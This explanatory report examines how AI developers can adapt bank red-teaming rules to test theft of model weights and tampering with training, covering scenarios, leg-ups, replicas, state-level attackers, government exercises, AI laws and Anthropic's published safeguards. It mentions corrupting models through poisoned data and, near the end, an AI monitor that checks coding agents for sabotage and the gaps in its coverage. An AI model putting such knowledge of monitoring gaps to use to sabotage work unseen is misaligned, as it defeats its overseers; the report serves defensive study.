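The threat intelligence provider researches likely attackers and what an outsider could find out about the company. It uses this research to propose scenarios, each with an attacker, a motive and a path from first entry to the goal. Under DORA, the head of the control team picks at least three scenarios, which together must cover attacks on the secrecy of information, on its correctness and on the availability of a service. For an AI developer, these could be theft of the weights, tampering with a training run, and shutting down the service that customers use.

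The European Commission allows at most one scenario that isn't based on intelligence about real attackers, such as one that tests a threat experts expect in the future. This keeps the exercise realistic but limits what can be concluded from the result. If all three scenarios imitate criminals who want money, stopping them is weak evidence that the company could stop an intelligence service. A developer can make this limit explicit by stating which of RAND's attacker classes each scenario represents. The speculative scenario may also be more useful to an AI developer than to a bank, because AI companies have a much shorter history as targets.

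The testers' goals are called flags. A flag might be a particular file or the ability to alter a particular record. To set the flags, the firm first writes a document listing all its critical functions, which ones the test will cover and why it leaves out each of the others. The firm's board approves this document. The ECB considers ten functions per test a sensible maximum and asks for at least one flag on every system in scope. Testers can change a flag during the test only if the head of the control team and the test managers agree.

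The flags are on a few systems, but the ECB lets testers reach them through any part of the firm's IT infrastructure. A narrow penetration test may put all other systems off limits, but a real attacker would go through an old payroll server if that was the easiest way in. So a developer that allows attacks only on the servers holding its weights will get a result that overstates how hard the weights are to reach.

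### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before a security test (NIST, 2008). In a DORA test, most of these rules are in the testers' attack plan, which covers permitted and forbidden methods, ethical limits on deceiving staff, lines of communication and the schedule for each scenario. The ECB also wants contracts to forbid testers from bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, or deliberately interrupting critical services. In the UK, testers need permission for the systems they attack, or they could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act.

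If the rules forbid a method of attack, the test doesn't show whether that method would work. The Bank of England notes that physical attacks may be beyond the scope of a CBEST test, whereas the ECB lets testers try to get into a building if the firm formally consents. A developer could do well in a test that excludes physical attacks even if strangers can walk into its data centre. Limits on when testers may work have a similar effect. Scarfone and colleagues mention organisations that permit certain tools only at certain times of day or on certain days. If testers may attack only during office hours, when the security team is fully staffed, the test doesn't show what would happen at night or on a weekend.

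### Starting access and help along the way

Real attackers may spend months preparing and break the law to learn about a company's internal network. Testers can't, so the ECB lets the company give them information, but only if an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and no ethical limits. Testers call this a "grey box" test. In a "black box" test, they get no such information.

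If the testers get stuck later on, the company's control team may also give them a "leg-up", such as an account or a connection to an internal network, so that they can attempt the next step. The parties plan leg-ups in advance, with deadlines, and the ECB requires a record of each one. It advises against leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off security controls.

Leg-ups save time but make the result harder to interpret. Suppose six testers spend four weeks trying to get hold of an employee's account and fail. The control team then gives them one, and five weeks later they reach a stand-in for the weights. The first stage shows only that this team would need more than 24 person-weeks to get an account. The second shows that getting from an employee's account to the stand-in takes at most 30 person-weeks, or up to 54 if the testers relied on things they had learned in the first four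 weeks. The exercise doesn't show that outsiders can reach the weights in nine weeks, because the testers never got an account on their own. The developer has learned that its inner defences are weak but still knows little about its outer ones.

The record should also include the reason for any leg-up. According to the ECB, testers may need one because time is short or because the company has protected itself successfully, but only the second reason reflects well on the company's security.

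Some scenarios deliberately start inside the network. The Bank of England wants every CBEST test to consider a malicious insider and an attack through a supplier. It has found simulations of highly privileged insiders valuable because a firm's defences may be less concentrated within the network than at its edge. These simulations don't test the edge itself. Scarfone and colleagues advise that a company testing both should usually start from the outside, especially if the same testers do both, because testers who have already seen the inside know things that an outsider would not.

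### Keeping the exercise secret

In arguing that tests should be kept secret, the European Commission explains that security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Advance warning therefore makes a company's systems look harder to enter than they are.

To keep the exercise secret, the participants use a code name for it. The control team includes people at the top of the incident reporting chain, who hear about any alarm and can contain the response. Otherwise, an employee who discovers the testers might call the police. In a CBEST test, the intelligence provider also reviews the firm's own threat intelligence work, but waits until the attack is over because its questions could reveal the test.

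A covert team will also get through less in twelve weeks than an open team would. Scarfone and colleagues point out that covert testers have to slow down their scans and other actions to avoid notice.

### The active phase and how it ends

The European Commission based the twelve-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, so that testers have enough time to go through every stage of an attack and reach the flags. Testers may run their scenarios at the same time or one after another. If they run three in a row, they have four weeks for each one to get in, move through the network, reach the goal and get out. RAND's OC3 attackers, by comparison, have several months for a single operation. When the schedule is short, some attacks that would have succeeded with more time are unfinished at the end, so the system looks harder to enter than it is.

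Testers report to the control team at least once a week. If they find a critical flaw, the ECB allows the company to repair it while the test continues. If the intelligence provider discovers a flaw before the attack and the firm repairs it at once, the Bank of England suggests that the testers can simulate the flaw later, so that the repair doesn't put them at a disadvantage. A success that depends on a simulated flaw is evidence of the company's security before the repair.

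If the defenders catch the testers and the control team finds no way to continue in secret, the exercise may switch to purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work together. One option is "catch and release", in which the testers resume after being caught. The European Commission counts this joint work towards the twelve weeks. Two firms could therefore both report a twelve-week test even if one was attacked in secret for all twelve weeks and the other for only five.

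The control team can stop the exercise at any time if it fears damage, and may suspend it if someone discovers a real intruder. Other stopping points are part of the plan. In a scenario about destruction, for example, the Bank of England allows testers to stop at a position from which they could do the damage, although it warns that this has less impact than a full test. The report should then state what position the testers reached. Any claim that the last step would have worked is an inference, since a remaining defence might have stopped it.

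Once the parties agree that the attack is over, the head of the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers remove whatever they installed and delete the passwords they collected, ideally after replaying the attack with the defenders. When the reports and the repair plan are complete, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. A firm can receive one even if the testers captured every flag.

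### What changes at an AI developer

Experts on AI security would like comparable rules for their field. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should work on. Specifications for top-tier red teaming came second in their ranking by cost-effectiveness. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. Until such specifications exist, developers have to adapt the banks' procedures themselves.

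Testers should not take real weights out of the company, because that would create the copy the company wants to prevent. Instead, the developer can put a harmless file in the same place to serve as the flag that testers try to capture. This stand-in should be as large as the real file and have the same access controls and monitoring. If it is small, testers can show that they can open it, but not that they could move terabytes of data without anyone noticing. A stand-in in long-term storage does not test the servers that run the model for customers or the machines on which researchers experiment with it, so a thorough exercise needs stand-ins in several places.

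Developers often train and run models on computers owned by cloud and data centre companies, and they cannot authorise an attack on someone else's machines. The ECB recommends that firms write permission for such testing into their contracts with suppliers. If a supplier refuses, the testers have to stay out of its systems, and the result leaves out anything an attacker could do from the supplier's side, such as through its administrators. If the supplier agrees, a few of its employees may have to join the control team, but its security staff should not know about the test. Under DORA, several financial firms that share a supplier can run a pooled test, with at least one scenario that includes the supplier's systems. AI developers that rent from the same cloud company could do the same.

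"An employee's account" is an ambiguous starting point for an exercise, because researchers at AI companies often need wide access to models, while an account in the sales department may be much further from the weights than one on the training team. The Bank of England advises testers and the control team to agree on the account's profile and privileges beforehand, and to consider using real user profiles and devices. Scarfone and colleagues recommend including worst cases, such as a malicious administrator. If the account can already open the weights, the exercise mainly tests whether the testers can get the file out unnoticed. Accounts with and without this access are both worth testing, because they test different defences.

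### Live systems or replicas

CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA all call for attacks on live systems, although the Bank of England makes exceptions for legal and ethical reasons. The European Commission acknowledges that these attacks can crash critical systems or destroy, alter or reveal data. Scarfone and colleagues list testing on duplicate systems as one way to reduce the risk.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a programme of government-led exercises that would include attempts to corrupt AI models. They advise against attacking a real training run, which could damage the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. Testers would instead work on isolated computers, with a copy of the training process and representative saved versions of a model. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this makes the exercise safer but somewhat less realistic, and they are not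 confident that it is realistic enough.

Their doubt seems justified. A replica reproduces the design of a system, but it probably won't reproduce the forgotten account, the exception someone made to meet a deadline, or the engineer who approves requests without reading them. If testers succeed on the replica because of a flaw in the design, the live system very likely has the same flaw. If they fail, the developer learns less than it would from a failure on the live system, which may have more ways in. A replica also can't show whether the staff would notice an attack, unless the same people monitor it alongside their normal work. It can also make an attack look too easy if its builders left out some of the live system's protections.

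Some attacks may be impossible to test properly on any affordable replica. A change made early in training might lose its effect in later stages, so a test that skips those stages could exaggerate the danger. Banerjee and Aarne say they are uncertain how to test attacks on the earliest stage.

Theft and tampering exercises probably need different arrangements. Copying a stand-in file changes little on the live systems, so a theft exercise can take place there with the precautions banks already use. A tampering exercise can also begin on the live systems and stop once the testers could change the training data or code. A second team can then test on a replica what such a change would do to the model. For the two results to describe a single attack, the second team has to start with exactly the access the first team gained. Banerjee and Aarne also divide the work in two, but their reason is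 that few teams are good at both breaking into networks and corrupting models.

For the second half, Banerjee and Aarne suggest several rounds, which they expect to show the minimum that defenders need in order to detect and block the attacks. In the first round, the testers have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and each later round takes away some of these advantages. This order is efficient because there is little need for the later rounds if the testers fail with every advantage. But Scarfone and colleagues advise the opposite order, with testing from the outside first. Testers who learned about the defences in the first round will still know about them in later rounds, so they will make the system look easier to attack than it would be for a newcomer. The developer could hire a new team for each round, at greater cost, but then different results between rounds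 might only reflect the teams' different levels of skill.

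## Can a red team stand in for a state attacker?

Hired testers have far fewer people, tools and legal freedoms than an intelligence service, so a developer that keeps hired testers out learns very little about how well its systems would withstand an attack by a state. Most proposals for better red teaming try to narrow this gap, either by making hired testers more like RAND's OC4 and OC5 attackers or by bringing in testers who work for a state.

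### Who could do the testing

| Tester | Skill | Access | Legal powers | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | Knows the systems well, but may share their builders' assumptions | Widest, all year round | The employer's permission, for its own systems | Weakest, since it reports to the company it tests | Salaries |
| Commercial firm | Experience from many clients | Whatever the contract allows | The client's permission | Relies on the client for its fee and the next contract | Fees, often high |
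| Government team | Secret tools and intelligence about real attackers | Needs the company's cooperation | Broad on government networks | Doesn't need the company's money, but has interests of its own | Public money and scarce staff |

An internal team already knows the network and can attack the same system again after every change. But its members may have to tell their own managers that a colleague's work is bad, and outsiders have little reason to trust its favorable findings.

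A client hiring a commercial red team can choose a cheap firm that finds little, and a firm that also sells repairs gains from finding whatever it knows how to fix. Gekker and colleagues point to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the audit failures at Enron and WorldCom and restricted auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. They suggest similar safeguards for AI security, such as separating audits from advice and rotating the assessors.

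Government testers have legal powers that companies lack, but mainly over the government's own systems. The Federation of American Scientists reported on a December 2011 US Army regulation that authorizes certified red teams to enter military networks remotely. A private developer would still have to agree to a test, and so would any cloud company whose machines it rents.

Government teams also have conflicts of interest. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep a newly found flaw in common software for its own use. Its government may also be in a dispute with the developer. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models. A developer might hesitate to show such a government the easiest way to reach its weights.

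### The gap at OC5

Gekker and colleagues discuss the limits of commercial testing in *AI Security Priorities*, their research agenda of July 2026. They started by interviewing five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met for a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed further projects and rated the importance of each one from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The ranking comes from this formula:

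cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project, which shares the credit equally with the existing ones. Before averaging, the researchers converted the 1-to-5 ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide.

Specifications for top-tier red teaming scored 1.27, second in the published table to a hub for AI security resources, which scored 2.29. They were third by raw score, because protocols for auditing AI companies scored 1.74 but are missing from the table, even though they are on the list of the ten most important projects. The specifications ranked this high mostly because they require little effort and lack competing projects. They ranked 16th in importance among the 20 projects with published scores, and the experts disagreed about them more than about any of the others.

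One person's rating could also have changed the result. If all 14 participants rated the project and one had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average importance would have fallen from 18 to about 11.6, its cost-effectiveness to about 0.82, and its rank to fourth in the published table. The ranking is evidence that some well-placed people think the specifications would be cheap and useful, but the project's exact position means little.

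The claim about OC5 comes from the chapter on red teaming, not from the vote. Individual experts wrote a chapter on each project after the ranking, using their own knowledge and research. According to the red teaming chapter, commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but no commercial service can fully imitate OC5. This is a professional judgement that is not based on measurement.

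The cost of matching an attacker's labour makes the judgement plausible. The table shows what a developer would pay for as much labour as each class of attacker can use, at the $8,000 per person-week from the earlier invented example.

| Attacker class | Labour | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 people × 13 weeks = 130 person-weeks | $1.04 million |
| OC4 | 100 people × 52 weeks = 5,200 person-weeks | $41.6 million |
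| OC5 | 1,000 people × 52 weeks = 52,000 person-weeks a year | $416 million a year |

A leading developer can afford an OC3 exercise at full scale. An exercise at OC4 scale would cost more than half of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. At OC5, recruiting is a bigger obstacle than money, because RAND's definition includes expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and the people who have it presumably already work for states.

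The gap between a red team and a state attacker is less urgent for companies that cannot yet stop weaker attackers. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry group working towards SL5, informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 in May 2025. She thought perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. A good commercial red team would probably break into a company at SL2, and the company would learn plenty from the test.

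### Who gains from the recommendation

Three of the co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and two of those three are co-founders who own shares in the company. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and reviewed the finished chapters.

RAND tried to manage this conflict of interest through peer review. It chose reviewers with no financial interest in the affected organisations and gave them the authors' full disclosure statement. It asked them whether the study's design could systematically favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

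This is a reasonable safeguard, but reviewers can only judge the study as it was done. They cannot find out how a different group of experts, invited by people with no commercial interest, would have voted. Gekker and colleagues list their reliance on professional networks as a limitation.

The OC5 claim partly goes against Irregular's interests, because it implies that such firms' services have a limit. But the proposed remedy is larger exercises with more access and bigger budgets, which Irregular could also sell.

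Sella Nevo also argues, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that commercial testers cannot replicate advanced state operations. This support is less independent than it looks, because Nevo led RAND's 2024 report on model weights and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. The field is small, and some of the same people worked on several of the documents that agree with each other.

### Giving testers a state's advantages

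If testers cannot develop a state's tools, the developer can give them what those tools would have obtained. For OC5 exercises, Gekker and colleagues suggest an insider's login, the network access an unknown software flaw would provide, physical access to buildings, and full knowledge of the system's design. Intelligence about real attackers would help the developer decide what to grant.

This is the most practical of the proposals, because it costs little and makes a team's failure more informative. A team that fails even with an administrator's account and the network plans has tested the inner defences much more thoroughly than one that never got past the login page. The developer also doesn't have to argue about whether a state could obtain such an account, since the exercise assumes that it could.

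Giving a red team access, such as an account, makes up only for the state advantages that the test's planners thought of. A state may have a method that no one else knows about, which the developer can't give to the testers. An account also doesn't make the testers harder to detect. If the defenders catch them in the second week, a state team that was better at hiding might still have stayed for a year.

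States can also combine several advantages. Suppose a company has eight independent layers of security, as RAND's SL5 benchmark requires. Testing whether it could survive the loss of any one layer takes eight exercises, each with a different layer already open. Testing the loss of any two layers takes 28 exercises, and any three takes 56. No developer will run that many, so someone has to choose the most likely combinations, and the result depends on that choice.

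### Stating the staff, budget and permissions

Companies often give red teams too little money, forbid realistic methods, or have no way to make anyone fix what the teams find. Gekker and colleagues therefore want specifications to set repair deadlines and to state, for each attacker class, the required person-years of elite expertise, the operating budget and the permitted methods. These methods could include deceiving staff, running malicious code and testing physical security. The researchers also want teams with expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI systems.

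Published requirements like these would make results easier to compare. If a developer reported passing an OC3 exercise, readers could look up what the exercise required, for example ten testers working for 13 weeks with permission to enter the building. Without a specification, the developer could make the same claim after a test by two people working remotely for two weeks.

Gekker and colleagues warn that some organisations may reject rules that are too rigid, while vague rules let a company spend too little and still claim compliance. Because a budget measures what goes into a test, a firm could also use up the required hours without trying very hard. To counter this, they suggest paying testers in ways that reward thorough searching.

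Nobody yet knows whether two teams working to the same specification would reach similar results. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors agree, and whether organisations that do well in assessments have fewer security incidents. Until such studies exist, an "OC5 specification" would mostly describe how ambitious an exercise was, and calling it a certificate that the developer can stop OC5 attackers would be misleading.

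### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise from June 1997, is the best-known case of a state testing its own defences at scale. Banerjee and Aarne cite it as the precedent for their proposal that the government test AI developers.

The idea came from Kenneth Minihan, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. According to Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA’s Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, few senior officers cared about intrusions into military networks, and Minihan wanted to show them what an attack could do. He needed a year to get permission. The Pentagon's lawyers doubted that it was legal to break into military computers even for a test, until the NSA's lawyers produced a 1990 presidential directive that allowed it with the defence secretary's written consent. The lawyers added one restriction,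 that the team use only commercially available equipment and software.

The red team prepared for three and a half months, so secretly that an NSA security employee became suspicious of the agency's own lawyer for keeping odd hours. The slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* show that the team only simulated the attack on power and telephone systems but did break into military networks.

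The organisers had set aside two weeks, with an option to extend, but the 25 testers needed only four days. On the first day they got into the centre that would transmit the president's orders in a war. Most of the officers responsible for its servers didn't notice. Kaplan writes that only one person in the whole Defense Department responded effectively, a technical officer in a Marine unit who took a server offline on his own initiative. The testers also found real intruders, who were using French internet addresses.

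*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) quotes the red team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, who recalled that "we only played about 30% of what we could have". If the same 25 people had worked full time on both the preparation and the attack, they would have put in about 400 person-weeks, which is three times the labour of an OC3 group but less than a tenth of what OC4 attackers can use.

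Eligible Receiver therefore showed that the defences could not stop an attacker much weaker than a state at full strength, but it did not show what such a state could do. The restriction on tools made the result more alarming. If the team had failed, the same restriction would have made the exercise almost useless as evidence about a hostile intelligence service.

In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, someone broke into Defense Department systems through a well-known flaw. The Joint Chiefs' slides list a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case investigators considered, but the FBI eventually served warrants on two 16-year-olds in California. The slides conclude that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system, so the department still had some of the weaknesses the exercise had exposed.

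After hearing the results of Eligible Receiver, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, asked who was in charge of fixing the problem and found that nobody was. The department set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998, and Martelle traces today's US Cyber Command back to it. He credits the exercise with leading to the command's creation, though the real intrusion that came between the two must have helped.

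The NSA exercise shows that a dramatic test can persuade leaders to act when warnings have failed. It gives weaker support to the idea that the test must be run by a government, because the NSA team used tools that a company could have bought. The team's main advantages were permission to attack live military networks and access to the top of the Pentagon. An AI developer can likewise give a commercial team permission to attack its live networks and access to its top executives.

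### A government programme for AI developers

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies set up a two-part programme. In one part, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, meaning the stores of training data, the computing clusters and the systems developers use to build models. In the other, specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with various levels of access and try to corrupt a model.

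One or two large AI companies would volunteer for the pilot phase, and two or three more could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The government would classify the results to keep attackers from using them, and share anonymised lessons among the participants.

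Starting with a small pilot makes sense, because neither side has experience with such exercises and a mistake could damage expensive systems. But the volunteers will probably be companies that already trust the government and their own security, so the pilot may make the industry look better defended than it is. The infrastructure exercises would also miss attackers who plant corrupted text in public data sources, which Banerjee and Aarne note doesn't require breaking into anything.

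Secrecy also has a drawback, because if all the results are classified, customers and the public cannot tell a company that resisted the NSA for months from one that gave way in four days. More than 20 years after the Eligible Receiver exercise, the leader of its red team was still campaigning for full declassification. The government could keep the testers' methods secret and still publish who took part, how long the attack lasted and whether the testers reached their goal.

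Nevo's more aggressive proposal would have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems, using physical intrusion, social engineering and software flaws that nobody else knows about. This would come closest to a real OC5 attack. It would also put the agencies' secret tools at risk, since a developer that detects one can study it and might leak it. The lawyers in 1997 ruled out using secret equipment on American networks, and today's agencies might hold back their best tools even without such a rule. If they did, a failed attack would be weak evidence of what the agency, or a rival state, could do when determined to get the weights.

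The quarterly schedule is also doubtful. The EU's rules for banks require the active attack in a test to last at least 12 weeks, and a quarter has only 13. Quarterly exercises would have to be much narrower than a bank's test, or they would overlap.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a red team exercise against an AI developer's own defences, though one could have taken place in secret. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models. That programme doesn't test how well companies protect their models. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports closer cooperation against espionage, which need not involve a trial attack.

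Testing has also gone in the opposite direction. An unnamed US official told Finley (2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*) that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had used one of the company's models to look for weaknesses in classified government systems. Anthropic and the government can evidently work together on sensitive tests even while in conflict over other matters.

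### Testers who never leave

A periodic exercise goes out of date as soon as the developer changes its systems. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be more valuable, and they point to nuclear power as a model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site, and others visit periodically. RAND's benchmark for SL4 already includes constant red teaming of the interfaces to the weights.

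Permanent testing has advantages over a twelve-week exercise every three years. Testers could probe a new data centre in its first week and check that a repair still works after the next software update. They could also wait for a holiday or a hectic product launch before striking, as a patient state attacker would.

The comparison with reactors is weaker in other respects. Resident inspectors mostly watch, whereas red teamers attack, and an attacker can study the testers and change its behaviour, which a reactor fault can't do. People who work at one site for years also make friends there and begin to see its habits as normal. Rotating the testers helps, but each new one has to learn the systems from scratch. The testers' accounts and notes would also be worth stealing, because they would amount to a current guide to the company's weaknesses.

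Permanent testing also provides limited statistical evidence. A resident team could make dozens of failed attempts in a few years, but the attempts would be far from independent because the same people would be using the same tools.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart helps lead, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail how to build such a system but includes little on how to prove that it works. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the requirements. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

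The draft includes a NIST requirement to test whether data can leave the system, but lets each company choose how often. It mentions penetration testing only in passages quoted from NIST and does not require a red team at OC5 strength. This may change, because the first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves much else to existing government standards and later revisions. For now, a company could declare that its building meets an SL5 standard without anyone from outside having tried to get in.

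One measure in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues reduces the need for a red team that can imitate a state. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave the area where the weights are stored, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to copy them. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries at most 1 megabit per second, copying them over that connection would take about 185 days, no matter how skilled the attacker is. The draft does not yet specify actual limits.

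Ordinary testers can check whether such a limit holds, and engineers can inspect the hardware that enforces it. A state could still try to tamper with that hardware or bribe someone to carry a storage device out. The limit also does little to protect a training method that fits on one page.

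## What must AI developers test, and what have they made public?

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to protect their models or to explain how they do it, but none sets a test that a developer's defences must pass. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to publish. Developers mostly describe their defences and seldom report attempts to get through them.

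### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

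Under that chapter, signatories should check their defences through external security reviews, red teaming and bug bounties. But each signatory sets its own "security goal", meaning the attackers it intends to stop, which must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. Signatories can also replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective. Unlike the EU's rules for banks, the code doesn't set a minimum length for a red team exercise.

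California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. A description of these protections is enough, so a developer could comply without hiring anyone to test them.

SB 53 can still indirectly require a test, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promises a yearly red team exercise, skipping one could break the law, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

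New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach of requiring developers to describe their security but not to prove that it works. Both laws apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A smaller company could fall outside both even if its model is valuable enough to be a target for theft.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines US legislation that would go further. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Five months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wanted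 rigorous tests and audits for the most advanced models, and the release of a model "blocked or reversed" if it did not meet high safety standards.

Such a law would set a pass mark for the models. To cover theft, it would also have to require testers to try to break into the developer's own systems.

Embedded evaluators might help show how close an ordinary account gets to the weights, because they would have access similar to an employee's. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Each one also adds a small risk, because an attacker could take over their account.

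*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei argues that developers should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the rules. Under that standard, a developer that passed a required test and later lost its weights might still have to pay damages.

| Text | Legal force | Security test required? | Pass mark |
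|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Yes, unless the signatory uses an equivalent measure | None; signatories choose their own goal |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No, only a description of security practices | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No, only a description | None |
| Amodei's proposals | None | Testing and auditing, though his June comparison concerned the models | High safety standards as a condition of release |

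### What Anthropic has published about its weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security half of ASL-3 is meant to protect the model's weights from attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) highlights four security measures: limits on how fast data can leave the network, procedures for approving changes, control over the software on employees' devices, and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions.

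Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February of that year, lists ten controls. Three of them match measures from the earlier report. The other seven are:

- hardware keys for logging in
- a ban on devices that the company doesn't manage
- restrictions on where employees can store weights
- hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts
- separation between networks
- central monitoring
- rejection of sensitive requests from unapproved network locations

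The longer list doesn't show that security improved between the two reports. Anthropic had already included several of these measures, such as hardware keys and central monitoring, in plans it published in October 2024. The list also doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need to get past the controls. Anthropic writes that the data limits make copying the weights "more time-consuming and detectable", but it doesn't say how many days a thief would need or how soon anyone would notice.

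The February report is more precise about the attackers Anthropic doesn't claim to stop. Three groups are out of scope for ASL-3:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with resources or backing like a state's
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it

Anthropic acknowledges that stopping state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". ASL-3 leaves out the insiders closest to the weights, so despite the similar name it is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which should withstand crime syndicates and insiders.

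The difference between SL3 and ASL-3 affects what a test result would mean. Suppose testers start with a researcher's account that can request access to the weights, and they copy a stand-in file within a day. The company would clearly fall short of SL3, but it could still say it meets ASL-3, because ASL-3 doesn't cover an attacker with that account.

Anthropic also names six categories of attack that its security programme considers: compromised devices, supply chains, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, attempts to gain extra privileges, and the removal of data. Unlike RAND's nine, they don't include a separate category for bribery and other ways of recruiting staff.

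Anthropic redacted part of its description of the two-person rule and the whole of another appendix, both for public safety reasons. The appendix on weight security doesn't include results from any penetration test or red team exercise. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common security standards. Auditors for these standards check whether a company has suitable controls and follows its own procedures, which is different from trying to defeat those controls.

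Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic gives the kind of figures the appendix lacks. Its employees use AI agents to write code, and another AI model checks some of the agents' work for signs of sabotage. In a pilot test, this monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. It also caught all 37 examples in a set from the UK's AI Security Institute, 98% of 46 from another outside group, and all five real transcripts that Anthropic had altered to include an attack. Anthropic also discloses weaknesses. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands, but not necessarily on the rest. People who review the agents' commands also tend not to be very careful.

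These figures concern misbehaving AI agents, but Anthropic could likewise report how many of its human testers' attacks the security team noticed. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) already gives the number of hours testers needed to get around its misuse safeguards. The report also rates theft of the weights as an unlikely way around those safeguards, so Anthropic's argument that its models are protected against misuse depends partly on its security.

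### How Anthropic's testing commitments changed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. The ASL-3 security standard in version 2, which took effect in October 2024, called for plans to audit the security programme. Anthropic expected these audits to include periodic independent testing by expert red teamers.

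Alongside version 2, Anthropic published safeguard plans that it labelled non-binding. It intended to have outside red teams and penetration testers simulate sophisticated attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. It also planned mock break-ins at its offices and fake model weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it is a big change for testers, because an employee with access to the weights is one of the most obvious starting points for an exercise.

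Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised under its old policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3, a complete rewrite from February 2026, kept the general aims of ASL-3 but dropped the specific lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals instead.

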